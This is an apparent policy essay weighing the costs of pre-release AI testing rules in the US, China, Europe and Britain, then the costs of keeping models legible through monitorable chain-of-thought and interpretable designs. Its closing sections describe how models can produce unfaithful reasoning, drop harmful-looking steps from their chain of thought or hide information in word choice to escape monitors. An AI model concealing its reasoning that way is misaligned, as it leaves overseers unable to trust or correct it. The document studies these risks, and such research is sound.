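Voluntary testing can make a mandate look less burdensome than it would be. Companies can choose which models to submit and when, and they can still release a model if the review runs late. Under approval regulation, a developer that expected poor results would also have to submit its model, and no developer could release a model until the regulator approved it. CAISI had only a few companies to deal with, and GPT-5.6 received an unusual amount of attention from senior officials, so a start-up in a queue of routine applications would be unlikely to get an answer in 13 days.

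The Fable 5 order, by contrast, overstates the burden of a planned review because it was an emergency recall. Anthropic had no warning, no published standard to meet and no date by which the government had to decide. Under a stable mandate, it would have submitted the model before launch, and customers wouldn't have come to depend on a model that was then withdrawn. The order is better evidence of what developers risk when the government has no regular process for acting on a concern.

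Other changes in the industry also make the effects of a short delay hard to detect. When a company's revenue more than doubles in a quarter, losing a few per cent of a new model's sales won't noticeably change the total. The delays hit two leading developers within weeks of each other, so there is no good comparison group, as there was in the medical device studies.

The effects on smaller firms would take the longest to appear, just as patenting changed only gradually after the FDA loosened its rules for medical devices. A permanent testing requirement for AI could change which start-ups investors fund and which models companies try to build, but the June order is only six months old and is not binding.

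## Binding rules before release in China and Europe

No American law required the government reviews of 2026. China has required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023, and the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them since August 2025. Both offer some evidence of how developers fare under binding rules, though they differ from the United States in many other ways.

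### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They were the country's first rules specifically for generative AI, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A provider needs a security assessment before launch if its service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this requirement covers nearly any chatbot open to the Chinese public.

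The government's first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. It would have required every provider to pass an assessment and use only "true and accurate" training data. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final version softened every major requirement and lists Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies that had commented. The final rules exempt research, internal use and any service that isn't offered to the public in China, so they don't cover many products sold only to businesses.

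How much a company must do depends on whose model it uses. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, explains that a company must file a service if it developed, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself. If it only connects its product to a model that someone else has filed, it can complete a simpler registration with local officials instead. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that filing involves two procedures, in which the company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its service with the provincial office.

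Under requirements from February 2024, summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the assessment covers training data, the model's answers and the provider's safety measures. The requirements list 31 risks, including discrimination, theft of trade secrets and content that threatens state power. The provider checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also tests the model with 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

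In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. A national standard replaced these requirements in November 2025 but kept the same general approach.

The Measures set no deadline for the assessment, and the CAC doesn't publish how long reviews take. Lawyers commonly advise companies to allow several months. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, 16 days after the Measures took effect. Baidu spent much of those five months waiting for the government to write the rules, so its case is a poor guide to how long an ordinary applicant waits.

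The number of approved services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that providers completed 446 filings in 2025. The February 2026 totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The April totals are the February totals plus the new entries in its later notice, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The June totals come from AppInChina.

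| End of month | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The system clears about 40 services a month, so it evidently does not block releases entirely. But the totals leave out companies that failed the review, gave up or never applied.

China is also adding assessments for particular products. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, describes rules for services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

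### How Chinese developers fared

The best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, although they trail the leading American models by some months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months and attributes the lag to export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and an American crackdown on distillation. Compulsory review has therefore not stopped Chinese developers from competing, and it isn't among the main causes given for their lag.

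The review does not cover most of a developer's work, and the delay mostly affects consumer products in China. A Chinese company can use a new model internally and sell it abroad without waiting for the CAC. It can also release the model's weights for download, because the Measures have no separate procedure for publishing them. A company that then uses the model to run a public service in China has to file that service. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and developers around the world could use them immediately.

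The rules probably influence competition between Chinese companies. A start-up that trains or fine-tunes its own model has to file it, while one that rents a filed model only has to register its application. This gives small companies a reason to rent from the large developers rather than compete with them. Renting is popular, with 598 registered applications, but many of those companies might have rented a model anyway because it's much cheaper than building one.

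Chinese developers also face little competition from American chatbots at home. The leading American companies don't officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the government's content rules would make it difficult to do so. This protection may well help Chinese developers more than the assessment hurts them. If a democratic country that welcomed foreign models adopted similar testing rules, its developers would bear a similar burden without the same protection.

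The Chinese result should not be applied directly to proposals for frontier models, mainly because China's tests mostly check whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. A developer can often fix a failure with a filter or a little extra training. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rarer expertise, and a failure may be harder to fix. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, notes that China's review is closely tied to information control, while the American tests concern national security and hacking. Both reviews still give the government an early look at models that would be hard to control after release.

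### China's shortage of computing power

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, so their distance from the frontier can't be used to measure how much regulation holds them back. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many Huawei chips were inside one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite photographs of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and combined this with sales data.

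The Horinger site has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Chip production data confirm that the shortage extends well beyond one site. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. US export controls limit Huawei's ability to catch up. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the difference to fall to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. The Council on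 Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

The chip shortage alone could explain a lag of several months. But Chinese developers also have many skilled researchers, a large protected market and, according to American officials, help from distilling American models. If these advantages offset much of the shortage, the review could still be slowing China down. The comparison rules out a crippling effect, but a delay of a few weeks would be too small to detect.

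### Two sets of duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. A developer of any general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is capable enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

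The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and often calls for at least state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce risks. A company that follows the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The company doesn't have to wait for approval, although the Commission can later restrict or recall the model. If a model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, the company can reuse some of its earlier work, much as Boeing can amend an old type certificate.

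High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. For most of the uses the act lists, such as hiring, the provider's own staff can do the assessment. An outside body assesses AI in products that already need an outside certificate, including many medical devices.

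The EU used a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus to delay the rules for high-risk systems. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, as Azamatov and colleagues report. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
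| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The full conformity rules don't apply yet, so nobody can measure how they affect developers. Companies may already be preparing for them or avoiding products they would cover, but the postponement makes it harder to tell when these effects began.

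### Estimates of compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system costing €170,000 would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and perhaps another €3,000–7,500 on verification, or about 5–9% of the system's price in total. The customer would spend a further €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

A study for the Commission by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies gave higher figures for companies starting from nothing. Meeting all the requirements for one such system would cost €29,277, or 17% of its price. A provider without a quality management system (documented procedures for building and checking its products) would pay €193,000–330,000 to create one and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

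That cost hardly depends on sales. The procedures cost 1–2% of revenue to set up if a company sells a hundred of these systems, but more than the customer pays if it sells only one. Peltzman described the same disadvantage for small drug companies and banks. Exempting internal research does not reduce this disadvantage.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He also predicted that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could lose 40% of its profits by deploying one high-risk system. This prediction assumes compliance costs of €400,000, close to the study's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance.

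CEPS researchers Laurer, Renda and Yeung objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had treated a theoretical maximum as typical. The 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems from companies that do none of the required work already. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and many companies already have a quality management system for other reasons.

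These objections make the €31 billion total look much too high, but they apply less to a start-up with only one product and no such procedures. All the estimates are forecasts from before the law existed, and they don't cover frontier models because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. Merlin Stein cited a more relevant estimate of less than 2% for the most capable models, but it doesn't include revenue lost through a delay.

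### Products that reached Europe late

Several American companies have launched AI products in the EU months after other markets, or withheld them altogether.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in about 180 other countries and territories | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy |
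| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta withheld them from European companies, starting in 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after the American launch in October 2024 | Apple cited a competition law that requires its products to work with rivals' |

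The companies and regulators mostly attributed these delays to privacy and competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't cause them, since all the delays began before those duties took effect in August 2025. The cases still show that developers will hold a product back from a market of about 450 million people when they're unsure what the law requires.

A developer's explanation for a late European launch isn't always complete. Apple released its AI features in French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought them to European iPhones, so translation may account for some of the delay. Companies also have a reason to blame rules they want changed. A better estimate of the rules' effect would compare American and European launch dates for many products, including those that launched in both places on the same day and attracted no attention.

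Late launches can help local rivals. In September 2024, while Meta was withholding its image-processing models from Europe, the French developer Mistral released Pixtral, an open-weight model that could process images. European companies that wanted such a model had one fewer alternative to it. Nobody has measured how many customers Mistral gained, and European businesses as a whole lost access to a potentially useful product.

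### Italy's month without ChatGPT

ChatGPT's suspension in Italy in 2023 was a small natural experiment. On 31 March, the Italian data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access for users in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for users to object to their data being used for training.

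In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools to get around the block rose, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

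*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, examined the daily output of over 36,000 programmers and found that the ban's effects varied with experience. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been losing time to the early chatbot, or they may have worked more carefully without it.

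The second result makes it unwise to treat the 50% fall as the typical effect of losing an AI model. Programmers also depend on AI much more in 2026 than they did in 2023, so a similar ban could now do more damage. The studies measure the harm to users when a product disappears without warning, which resembles the withdrawal of Fable 5 more than a planned test before launch. They provide almost no evidence about OpenAI's standing against its rivals.

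### Britain's fear of losing access

The British government worries more about losing foreign models than about burdening British developers. On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not be required by law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, quotes his concern that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds argued that the race was largely between the United States and China, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) gives a similar account.

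Officials also fear that creating a new regulator could lose the AI Security Institute its early access to American models, which developers currently give voluntarily. British experts might then learn less about dangerous models under a stricter law than they do now.

The same dependence is part of the case for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to models before release, or that anything will be done when it and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants developers to provide safety evidence before release, and it wants legal powers to examine models and stop their deployment. It argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that Britain could earn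 money by exporting its testing expertise. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, also wants testing before release to become normal. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers. She wants this because "released models cannot be recalled", according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). That is especially true of open-weight models, which British users could download from abroad whatever Parliament decided. She was asking for a common practice among developers, which would avoid Reynolds's objection to Britain acting alone.

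The British government is still seeking some compulsory powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that ministers added to a cybersecurity bill in October. It would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Testing only when officials see a reason would burden developers less than mandatory testing of every model, but it would be less predictable.

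Reynolds is right that companies sometimes withhold products, but Google, Apple and Meta eventually released most of the products they had held back from Europe. Italy, whose population is somewhat smaller than Britain's, acted alone against ChatGPT, and OpenAI returned within a month. However, the changes Italy wanted were fairly cheap, and they were based on a privacy law that OpenAI had to follow across the EU anyway. A company would have less reason to comply with a safety test unique to Britain.

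A developer's likely response depends on what Britain requires. If a developer earned $300 million a year there and a test cost $10 million, leaving would cost far more than complying, so the developer would probably stay and might launch in Britain a few weeks late. Leaving would become more attractive if the law could force the developer to change a model worldwide or reveal valuable secrets. Britain could reduce the risk by accepting tests that developers already undergo in the United States, but it would then depend on American testing as well as American models.

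Even a British law that drove companies away would have little effect on competition between leading developers, because Britain is only about 3% of the world economy. It would mainly hurt the British businesses that use the models.

### What a comparison of countries can establish

Europe already trailed the United States in producing notable AI models before the AI Act's testing duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so those duties can't have created the gap. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Fear of future rules or the EU's older privacy law might have contributed, but so might Europe's smaller supply of venture capital and its fragmented markets.

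The United States and China differ in funding as well as regulation. The same Stanford report put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though China's figure leaves out much of its government's spending. With so few countries and so many differences between them, even a sophisticated statistical model couldn't isolate the effect of a testing rule. The comparison also can't show how far behind China would be without its filing system.

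China's experience is enough to show that a government can require an assessment before public launch without removing its developers from international competition, at least when the tests are routine and the developers can release abroad. It doesn't show that developers would stay competitive under a rule that prohibits any use of a model until a regulator has assessed its most dangerous abilities.

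Researchers could learn more from comparisons within each system. They could measure how long Chinese companies wait between releasing a model abroad and offering it to the public at home. They could also check whether many AI companion services stop growing just below 100,000 monthly users, the threshold for the second assessment. In Europe, they could see whether launch delays grew more after August 2025 for models above 10²⁵ operations than for those below. Both groups would face the same European market, although the companies that build the larger models are wealthier.

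## What it costs to make AI models legible

The burden of making a model legible ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computation, depending on what the rule requires. The better evidence comes from lending, where US law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and from experiments on language models. China's filing system and the EU's model evaluations offer little evidence because neither requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable.

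### Reasons for refusing a loan

A traditional credit scorecard adds up points for things like income and payment history, so a US lender that uses one can easily explain a refusal by listing the items on which the applicant lost the most points. With a more complicated model, the lender has to estimate how much each item contributed to the result.

Complex models predict defaults somewhat better than simple ones. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, beat logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) found a similar but modest advantage for US mortgages. However, *Deep learning for credit scoring: Do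 or don't?* (Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2021) found that deep neural networks did no better than shallower ones.

Even a small improvement can be worth paying for. If a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default, a model that lowered the default rate from 5% to 4.9% would save it $600,000 a year.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones for tabular data, such as lenders' records, in which each row is a person and each column has a clear meaning. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it can take more computation and expertise than training an opaque model.

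Rudin's team tested this in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to use an opaque model to predict which of about 10,000 homeowners would fall seriously behind on a credit line, then explain the model's predictions. Her team instead built a transparent model that sorted the data into groups, such as past late payments, and gave each group its own small score. It got a little under three-quarters of cases right, about the same as the best opaque models.

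Rudin also objects to explaining opaque models after the fact. If such an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. If it doesn't, some applicants will receive wrong reasons.

Auditing opaque models may work better than banning them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared simple, fully transparent lending models with complex ones that a regulator checks for a particular problem, such as racial disparities. The complex models did better for both the lender and the regulator if the regulator used a tool designed for that problem. General-purpose explanations worked less well.

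A duty to give reasons therefore costs a lender little. A duty to use only transparent models may reduce accuracy, though often not by much. Neither finding applies easily to a chatbot, because the FICO data had 23 columns, each with a meaning a loan officer would recognise, while a language model has billions of weights and takes in text on any subject.

### Why written reasoning is readable

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack, but it can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written text to a scratchpad for working through a hard maths problem.

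If a problem needs more consecutive steps than a model's layers can perform in one pass, some of the reasoning must pass through the text it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can usually understand this text because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary sense, although there is no guarantee that they will continue to do so.

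*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that anyone with a model's design, training recipe and deployment settings can calculate before training begins. Among open-weight models, opaque serial depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly. A limit on this depth would be unusually convenient for developers because they would know whether a model complied before paying to train it.

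Training can make a model's written reasoning less readable even if its design stays the same. Developers commonly reward reasoning models for correct answers regardless of how they reach them, so a model may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Penalizing long reasoning can lead it to skip important steps, and rewarding reasoning that looks harmless can teach it to leave out whatever looks harmful.

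Ordinary progress also seems to reduce the need for written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

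A legislator could ban certain designs, which would leave developers free to improve their models in other ways but wouldn't stop the decline in legibility. Capping what a model may do without writing out its reasoning could stop it, but developers might have to give up better base models, which would be a far greater loss.

### How to score readability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measures two properties of a model's chain of thought. Legibility, in the study's narrower sense, is whether the user could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. Another language model grades each property from 0 to 4. A chain of thought in a language the user can't read could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if it included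 every step.

They graded only correct answers to hard problems, because the model might not need the written steps on an easy problem, and a wrong answer might come with muddled text just because the model was confused. To check the grader, they damaged good examples by encoding the text, swapping in nonsense words or deleting steps, and the scores fell as they should.

They then converted the scores of five models into percentages.

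| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Models with readable reasoning were competitive in 2025, so developers gave up little to get it at that time. In its pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening in later models, some faster than the institute had expected.

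### The price of keeping reasoning readable

DeepSeek ran one of the few direct tests of how making a model's reasoning legible affects its performance. Its models tended to mix languages while reasoning, so it added a reward for staying in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a model with 7 billion weights, the reward kept the language consistent, left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Mixed languages are a mild problem because a reader can translate them. Preventing a model from reasoning in a private shorthand might lower performance more.

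OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and reveal more of its reasoning, but it uses more computation in total, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

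The size of the tax depends on the two models. The computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it writes. If the small model were a quarter of the size of the large one but had to write six times as many tokens, it would use 1.5 times the computation. Users might also wait longer. The method stops working at the frontier, where no amount of extra reasoning may be enough for a smaller model to match the most capable one at full effort.

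Extra training may be a cheaper solution. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a final training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought gives more information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved for all three. If the method works on frontier models, developers might only have to pay for one more stage of training and accept any loss of ability it causes.

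Evidence from small models is mixed on whether making a model's reasoning easier to monitor reduces its capability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between models' capability and how easy they were to monitor. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, instruction-following training made the reasoning much easier to monitor but substantially reduced performance. In other cases, capability and monitorability rose together.

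### Gains from reasoning in internal vectors

A rule that protected written reasoning would probably limit designs that reason in vectors, the lists of numbers inside a model. When a model writes a word, it discards most of the information in the vector that produced it. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues avoided this loss by feeding the vector straight back into the model as its next input. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

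| Test | Written reasoning: accuracy (tokens) | Internal vectors: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) |
| Simple logic | 98.8% (93) | 99.8% (9) |
| Logic that requires planning | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) |

Based on these results, a ban on vector reasoning would lower accuracy by almost 20 percentage points on the planning problems but would not lower it on school maths, where written reasoning was more accurate. It would also make every answer longer. The results come from GPT-2, which is so far from a frontier model that they mainly show how much the loss in accuracy can vary between tasks.

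Another design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, repeats some of the model's layers before writing each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Its scores on reasoning tests rose as it repeated the layers more times, up to the amount of computation that a 50-billion-weight model would use.

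*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a looped model with 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. It ran its layers four times, so it used about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion weights and mostly saved memory. A developer that had to give up looping could get similar results from a larger model, but would need more memory to run it.

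Frontier models may already use this design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of its Astra model to reduce the computation needed for each prompt. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, the company has already voluntarily given up some efficiency for legibility, but it hasn't said how much. That figure would be more useful to legislators than any result from GPT-2.

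### Models that people can read from the inside

The most demanding rule would require people to understand a model's internal workings. In an ordinary model, a single neuron responds to many unrelated things and connects to thousands of other neurons, so researchers struggle to say what it does. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

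The researchers tested the models on 20 simple programming tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections, and they could explain every one.

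Understanding a circuit can help predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. At that rate, matching a $300 million training run would cost at least $30 billion. Epoch AI estimated that AI costs fall 13-fold each year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would cancel out about 1.8 years of progress, and a thousandfold increase about 2.7 years.

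These calculations assume that the method would work at the frontier, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that researchers still find it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once seems to sacrifice much less performance than removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer respond to any token. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what activated a neuron and then predict from that description whether the neuron would respond to new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the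 time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

The interpretable model's layers had to be eight times as wide as the ordinary model's. By training 35 versions, the researchers found that the prediction error, L, approximately followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error slightly, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Since most of the added neurons are inactive at any moment, a well-designed system could avoid much of the extra computation. The researchers therefore suggest that large interpretable models might not have to sacrifice performance, but a five-layer model of children's stories is a weak basis for predicting the cost at the frontier.

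Other legible designs also have moderate drawbacks at small scale. Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word a set of fixed meanings that people can inspect and edit. Their model needed 37% more weights than an ordinary one to match it (170 million versus 124 million). *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) trained models with 125 million weights to use units that switch clearly on or off. Too much pressure to do so produced units that never changed and so conveyed no information, but a correction restored both legibility and quality.

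The start-up Guide Labs tried this at a larger scale with Steerling-8B, released in February 2026. The model has 8 billion weights and makes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can examine. The company said the model had about 90% of the capability of comparable models and used less training data. A user can see which concepts influenced a word in the output, but most of the computation that selects those concepts is as hard to follow as in any other model. Steerling therefore wouldn't satisfy a strict rule about a model's internals, although it might satisfy one that required developers to trace outputs to recognisable concepts.

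Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), who support such rules, want developers to build models from separate modules with sparse connections and permanent records for auditors. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, they accept that these constraints reduce a model's raw capacity, but they don't measure the reduction.

### What developers disclose

Frontier developers already publish some information about legibility. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compared the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October.

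| What a developer could report | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and details of the model's design | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Whether it reflects the actual computation | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour monitors miss | Partial | Partial | Partial |
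| How much reading the reasoning helps monitors | Full | Full | Full |

The companies define and test these properties differently, so their scores can't be used to tell whose models are most legible. Google DeepMind uses a readability scale in line with the one Davies and Bearman recommend. Davies and Bearman expect fuller reporting to be fairly cheap because developers already publish long safety documents with each model.

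The disclosures show that frontier models are becoming less legible. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and a large increase in what the model can do without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. OpenAI released Astra anyway, so public disclosure alone may not preserve legibility.

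None of the five measures covers what a developer gives up to keep its models legible. A company could report perfect scores without revealing whether achieving them took 1% or 50% more computation. Davies and Bearman note that developers may hesitate to make such sacrifices unless their competitors do the same, which raises the question of who would gain or lose from a mandate.

### When the written reasons are not the real ones

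Davies and Bearman describe several ways in which a model's readable reasoning can differ from the reasoning that produced its answer. The model may choose an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, even though the words themselves are irrelevant. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained models that could solve certain problems after writing a row of meaningless dots but failed without them. A model could also hide information in its choice of words.

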